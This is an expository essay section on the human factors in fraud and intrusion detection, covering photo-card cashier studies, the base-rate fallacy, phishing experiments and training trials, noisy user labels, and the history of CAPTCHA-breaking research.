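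Language models also make it cheaper to write a different message for every target. In late 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues tested personalised phishing on 101 people. Fully automated messages got 54% of recipients to click, the same as messages written by human experts, while ordinary phishing got 12%. They estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when it targets large audiences. That estimate depends on the share of clicks that earn money, which they did not measure. In the Storm campaign, only one visit in 376 led to an attempted purchase.

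A scammer who automates everything else still needs a bank, card network or cryptocurrency exchange to collect the $2,000 in the example. A language model doesn't make it much easier to keep a new account open with any of them.

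## The people inside the system

Classifiers rely on people. A cashier may have to decide whether a face matches a photograph, an operator whether an alarm is real, and an employee whether to trust a message that the filter passed. Users also supply the labels that filters learn from. An attacker can exploit mistakes by any of these people.

### Matching faces to photographs

In the 1990s some British banks printed customers' photographs on credit cards, so cashiers had to match faces to photographs. In a study published in 1997, the psychologists Richard Kemp, Nicola Towell and Graham Pike of the University of Westminster tested how well cashiers did this. They took over a London supermarket and had 44 students shop there with four photo cards each. One card showed the student's current appearance, and another showed the student with cosmetic changes. The other two were fraudulent and showed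 other people, one who looked similar to the student and one who looked quite different. According to Times Higher Education, all the cards bore genuine signatures, so cashiers had to detect the fraud from the photograph.

Six regular cashiers worked the tills, and the researchers had warned them to look out for fraudulent cards. The Independent's *Photo-cards lose credit* reported that the cashiers still accepted 64% of the cards with a photo of someone who looked like the shopper and 35% of those with a photo of someone who didn't. They also rejected 14% of valid cards. With only 44 shoppers, the rates for fraudulent cards could be off by about 14 percentage points. Kemp expected cashiers to catch even less fraud in ordinary conditions.

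Banks that issued photo cards nevertheless claimed that fraud had fallen. In his textbook, Anderson reported that losses at one Scottish bank dropped to less than 1% of the expected amount, and he attributed this to deterrence. A thief with a stolen wallet usually can't choose whose face is on the card. If cashiers accept a dissimilar photograph 35% of the time, he would get through three purchases in a row only 4% of the time. But a thief with many stolen cards could pick one with a similar face and get through all three 26% of the time. Thieves may also have switched to cards without photographs, which would have moved some of the losses to other banks.

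### Alarms that are mostly false

Half the cards in the experiment were fraudulent, but in a real shop hardly any are. Suppose one card in 1,000 is stolen, every thief carries a card whose photograph doesn't resemble them, and cashiers make the same mistakes as in the supermarket. In 100,000 purchases, the cashiers would stop 65 of the 100 thieves and turn away almost 14,000 honest customers, so fewer than one refusal in 200 would be correct.

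People tend to overlook this effect, which psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. The Swedish researcher Stefan Axelsson applied it to intrusion detectors in a 1999 conference paper, and in fuller form in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. The share of alarms that are real is then

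P(attack | alarm) = I × D / [I × D + (1 − I) × F]

Here I is the share of records that belong to attacks (20 in a million), D is the detection rate, and F is the false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector that checks a million records a day raises about 1,000 false alarms. Even if it catches all 20 attack records, only about 2% of its alarms (20 of 1,020) are real.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms if it catches everything | Real alarms if it catches 70% |
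|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 95% | 93% |

The detection rate makes little difference to these percentages. Axelsson concluded that a useful detector would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000. Several of the detectors he reviewed had rates ten to a thousand times higher, though a few came close to his target.

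He assumed his frequencies and acknowledged that they were subjective. An intruder who stays for days would also leave far more than ten records, which gives the detector more chances to raise an alarm. Operators can therefore wait for further evidence before acting. If a detector catches every attack and flags 0.1% of harmless records, a second alarm raises the probability of an attack from 2% to 95%, provided that false alarms occur independently. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) proposed waiting-time policies of this general kind. However, a real intruder can keep working while the operators wait.

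Axelsson found no experiments on how operators of intrusion detectors cope with false alarms. Studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Burglars had long known how to exploit this, and Axelsson cites advice from 1948 to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms and will be less alert if it goes off.

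People also miss rare targets when no alarm distracts them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. The volunteers had got used to answering "no" and stopped searching sooner. In effect, a person's threshold changes with the number of targets he expects, unlike a program's threshold, which is fixed by its designer.

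### Messages that pass the filter

Employees looking for dangerous mail have the same difficulty. UC San Diego Health, a hospital system with about 23,000 employees, receives about 30 million emails a month, and its filter blocks half of them. Even with a 99.9% success rate, about 15,000 malicious messages could get through, according to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025). That would be one in 1,000 delivered messages, and less than one per employee each month. In 2018, Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock tested people on simulated inboxes and found that participants were worse at spotting attacks when attacks were rarer.

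People often fail to spot fakes even when they know to look for them. Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006), in *Why Phishing Works*, showed 22 people 19 websites, 12 of them fraudulent, and asked which were genuine. On average they judged 11.6 correctly, when guessing would have given 9.5. The most convincing fakes fooled 90% of the participants. Almost a quarter judged sites only by their contents, never looking at the address bar or the browser's other security indicators. When a further site triggered a warning about its security certificate, 15 of the 22 went ahead without hesitation.

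Phishers also deceived people who did look. Some registered an address with "paypai" in place of "paypal". A program that compares addresses letter by letter will detect the difference but a person may miss it, whereas spammers who wrote "V1agra" relied on readers recognising a word that a program missed. Phishers also put a picture of a padlock inside the page, where any designer can place one, because many users knew only that a padlock meant safety.

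Dhamija and colleagues found no significant link between participants' scores and their age, education or hours of computer use. But with 22 participants, a correlation had to exceed about 0.42 to be significant, so the study can't rule out moderate effects.

People are much more likely to fall for a phishing email that seems to come from someone they know. In 2005 researchers at Indiana University collected information about students' friends from social networking sites. They then sent students an email that seemed to come from a friend and led to a site asking for their university password. Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Social Phishing*, reported that 72% entered a valid password, compared with 16% when the same message came from a stranger with a university address. The groups contained 487 and 94 students, according to the blog post *social phishing … be very scared* (2007),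 so chance can't explain the difference. Simple spam filters were unlikely to stop such mail unless they could detect a forged sender, because it otherwise looked like ordinary correspondence.

The researchers then told everyone about the experiment and opened an anonymous blog for comments. Nobody admitted in any of the 440 posts to falling for the message. Some people wrote that they never would, and were speaking up for friends who had. Jagatic and colleagues concluded that surveys probably severely underestimate phishing because they rely on victims to admit what happened.

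Frank Stajano and Paul Wilson looked for the reasons behind such results in an older trade. Wilson, a magician, had helped to recreate hundreds of street scams for the BBC programme *The Real Hustle*, which filmed unsuspecting members of the public with hidden cameras. In 2009 they drew seven principles from these scams:

- Distraction: people who are concentrating on one thing overlook others.
- Social compliance: people obey apparent authority.
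- Herd: they relax when others seem to be taking the same risk.
- Dishonesty: a victim who has agreed to something illegal is afraid to report the fraud.
- Deception: things and people are not always what they seem, and hustlers can arrange what a victim sees.
- Need and greed: someone who knows what a person wants can manipulate him.
- Time: people under time pressure decide differently.

In one scam, a woman in a bar pretends to have lost a valuable ring and promises the barman a large reward. After she leaves, her accomplice claims to have found the ring and offers to sell the barman a worthless one for part of the reward. The barman hurries to buy it, and can hardly complain afterwards without admitting that he had hoped to cheat the finder. Stajano and Wilson argued that engineers should expect people to behave in these ways and design systems accordingly. Their evidence is detailed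 but comes from scams chosen for television, so it doesn't measure how often each principle works.

### What training changes

Many employers respond to phishing by sending staff fake phishing messages. Anyone who clicks sees a web page of advice. Early laboratory studies found that this training helped, but they used volunteers who had set aside time to learn.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied it at UC San Diego Health, with 19,789 employees, ten different messages and eight monthly campaigns. The hospital system assigned employees at random to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page if they clicked. These are the results for four of the messages:

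| Subject of the message | Clicked, control group | Clicked, trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Across all ten messages, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of message affected how often people clicked far more than training did. How recently someone had completed the compulsory annual security course had no significant effect.

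The trained employees mostly ignored the advice. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking afterward than those who received it but didn't finish. The exercise may work, or careful people may be more likely to finish it. Completing a static page of advice brought no such benefit, which is some evidence that the exercise itself helps.

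A reduction of 1.7 points does little to stop an attacker who needs only one victim. Suppose he writes to 100 employees, each with an independent 10% chance of clicking. The probability that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 99.997%. If training lowers each employee's chance to 8.3%, the probability is still 99.98%.

The results also suggest that the problem isn't limited to a few careless employees, since 56% of employees clicked at least once over eight months. On average, about 12.7% of recipients clicked on each message. If everybody had been equally likely to click, about 66% would have done so at least once. The actual figure was lower because some people clicked more than others.

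Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) examined those differences in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, using records of 17 campaigns at a large university. Employees who clicked on one message clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. The researchers attribute most repeat clicking to lasting differences between people. They estimate that clicking and then seeing an advice page raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. An effect at the upper end would account for most of the 11-point gap, so their conclusion depends on the true effect being nearer the lower end. They could not fully separate the effect of the advice from that of the click, because everyone who clicked saw a page.

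Both studies have limits. Ho and colleagues worked with one organisation and counted clicks rather than stolen passwords, and an error page may have made some of the control group suspicious. Other randomised workplace studies have found small benefits, no benefit, or harm. Together, these results make it hard to blame users for failing to learn. A message about vacation policy works because employers do send such messages and employees are supposed to read them.

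Cormac Herley, who modelled how scammers choose their victims, argued in 2009 that users often behave sensibly when they ignore security advice, because following it takes more time than it saves. An hour of annual training for 20,000 employees adds up to about ten years of full-time work for one person. Ho and colleagues thought an organisation would probably get more from technical defences, such as hardware keys for logging in and password managers that fill in a password only at the correct web address. A password manager compares addresses exactly, so it won't fill in a PayPal password at "paypai", although a determined user can still copy the password by hand.

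### Reports and labels

Users can also help a filter by reporting what it missed. In the campaigns that Hydari and colleagues studied, employees reported 5.6% of the messages they received. If 100 employees receive the same message and report it independently at that rate, the chance of at least one report is 99.7%. The defender needs only one report, but it should come quickly because the attacker needs only one click. At Indiana University, 70% of successful password thefts happened within 12 hours, and a report in the first few minutes could have prevented many of them. Reporting works against mass mailings but helps much less when an attacker writes to one person.

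Users' reports also become training labels, and users make mistakes. Some press "report spam" to get rid of a newsletter they once signed up for, and others mark a convincing fraud as legitimate. In 2008 D. Sculley and Gordon Cormack showed that noisy labels could badly damage some of the best spam filters of the time, even without an attacker deliberately supplying bad training data. They adapted the filters to cope with random errors. Real users' errors were harder to handle, because people tend to disagree about the same kinds of message, and a filter can learn a consistent mistake as if it were a rule.

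A few people send many of the reports. Employees who had reported one simulated message reported the next one 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. A filter that learns from such reports reflects the judgement of its most diligent users, who may receive different mail from their colleagues.

### When the learned program is the attacker

In a CAPTCHA, the defender shows a visitor something that people can read but programs supposedly can't, such as distorted letters, and the attacker, rather than the defender, uses the classifier. Webmail companies adopted these puzzles around 2000 because spammers were using programs to open accounts in bulk. Spammers who put their advertisements into pictures also relied on programs' difficulty reading text in images.

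In 2003 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik at Berkeley attacked EZ-Gimpy, a puzzle Yahoo used that showed one distorted word on a cluttered background. Their program compared shapes in the picture with stored examples of letters, then looked for a dictionary word that fitted. It solved 92% of these puzzles and 33% of a harder version, which showed several overlapping words and required the visitor to name three.

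In 2004, Kumar Chellapilla and Patrice Simard of Microsoft divided the task of reading a CAPTCHA into finding each character and recognising it. They used a neural network for the recognition and broke several commercial designs, with success rates from about 5% to 66%. Recognition was easy for programs, so the two researchers advised designers to make the characters hard to separate instead.

Microsoft followed this advice in a puzzle with eight characters and extra arcs drawn among them. Its designers wanted programs to succeed no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Jeff Yan and Ahmad Salah El Ahmad of Newcastle University broke it in 2008 with simple steps. They gave each connected group of dark pixels its own colour, discarded the groups that looked like arcs, and split those that contained more than one character. This separated all eight characters correctly in 92% of the puzzles. Assuming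 that a program recognises each separated character 95% of the time, as earlier work suggested, the overall success rate is

0.92 × 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.61

The attacker could therefore expect to succeed about 6,000 times as often as the designers intended. Even a much lower rate would be enough for him, because he loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. Spammers could also pay people to solve the puzzles. Marti Motoyama and colleagues found in 2010 that such services charged about $1 for a thousand solutions.

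Programs have since overtaken people at many of these tasks. In 2023 Andrew Searles and his colleagues had 1,400 people solve CAPTCHAs from popular websites. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and were right 50% to 84% of the time. According to earlier papers, programs took less than a second and were right almost every time, though Searles's team didn't run those attacks themselves. In 2024 researchers in Zurich reported a program that solved every picture puzzle it was given in Google's reCAPTCHA v2.

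Many websites now show a puzzle only to visitors who seem suspicious, or show none at all. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, released in 2018, scores each visitor's behaviour, and the website chooses a threshold. Defenders are thus relying on a classifier again, which attackers again try to evade by imitating normal visitors. Other sites make the visitor's browser do a small computation, much like the computational puzzles once proposed for email.

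### The psychology of security

Bruce Schneier's essay *The Psychology of Security* (2008) begins by distinguishing feeling secure from being secure. He argued that people can misjudge how severe a risk is, how likely it is, what a defence costs, how well the defence works, and how to compare the risk with the cost. He drew on experiments by psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which suggest, for example, that people overestimate dangers they can easily picture. Attackers and vendors can both profit from such mistakes. Vendors, for instance, can sell a product that makes people feel safe even if it does little to protect them.

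Anderson and Tyler Moore came to psychology from economics, where models usually assume that people pursue their own interests rationally, and they saw that assumption fail in phishing. In his textbook, Anderson argued that engineers build warnings for people who think like engineers, then blame everyone else for not understanding them. He asked whether a bank that expects customers to spot fraud by analysing web addresses might be discriminating unlawfully against women, if women find this harder on average. In the Indiana experiment, the message from a friend deceived 77% of women and 65% of men. But Dhamija and colleagues found no significant difference between the sexes, and neither study tested the reason Anderson had in mind for such a difference.

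Critics doubt that a list of biases explains much. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected in 1996 that labels such as "availability", Kahneman and Tversky's term for judging by what comes easily to mind, are vague enough to account for almost any result afterwards. A news story about phishing might make an employee more cautious because he can picture the danger, or careless because he thinks only fools get caught. Psychologists have a named bias for each outcome, but an employer can't use the names to predict which will occur.

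The same objection applies to Stajano and Wilson's principles. Legitimate shops announce sales that end tonight, and managers send urgent instructions, so time pressure and authority don't distinguish fraud from ordinary business. The principles also don't explain why a message about vacation policy fooled four times as many people at UC San Diego Health as one about enrolling for benefits.

Some researchers have tried to make more specific predictions. Hydari and colleagues found that people who clicked once were especially likely to click again if the next message used similar persuasive cues. NIST's Phish Scale rates a message by how many visible signs of fraud it contains and how closely its story fits the recipient's work. An employer can test the scale by rating a message before sending it and then comparing the rating with the number of clicks.
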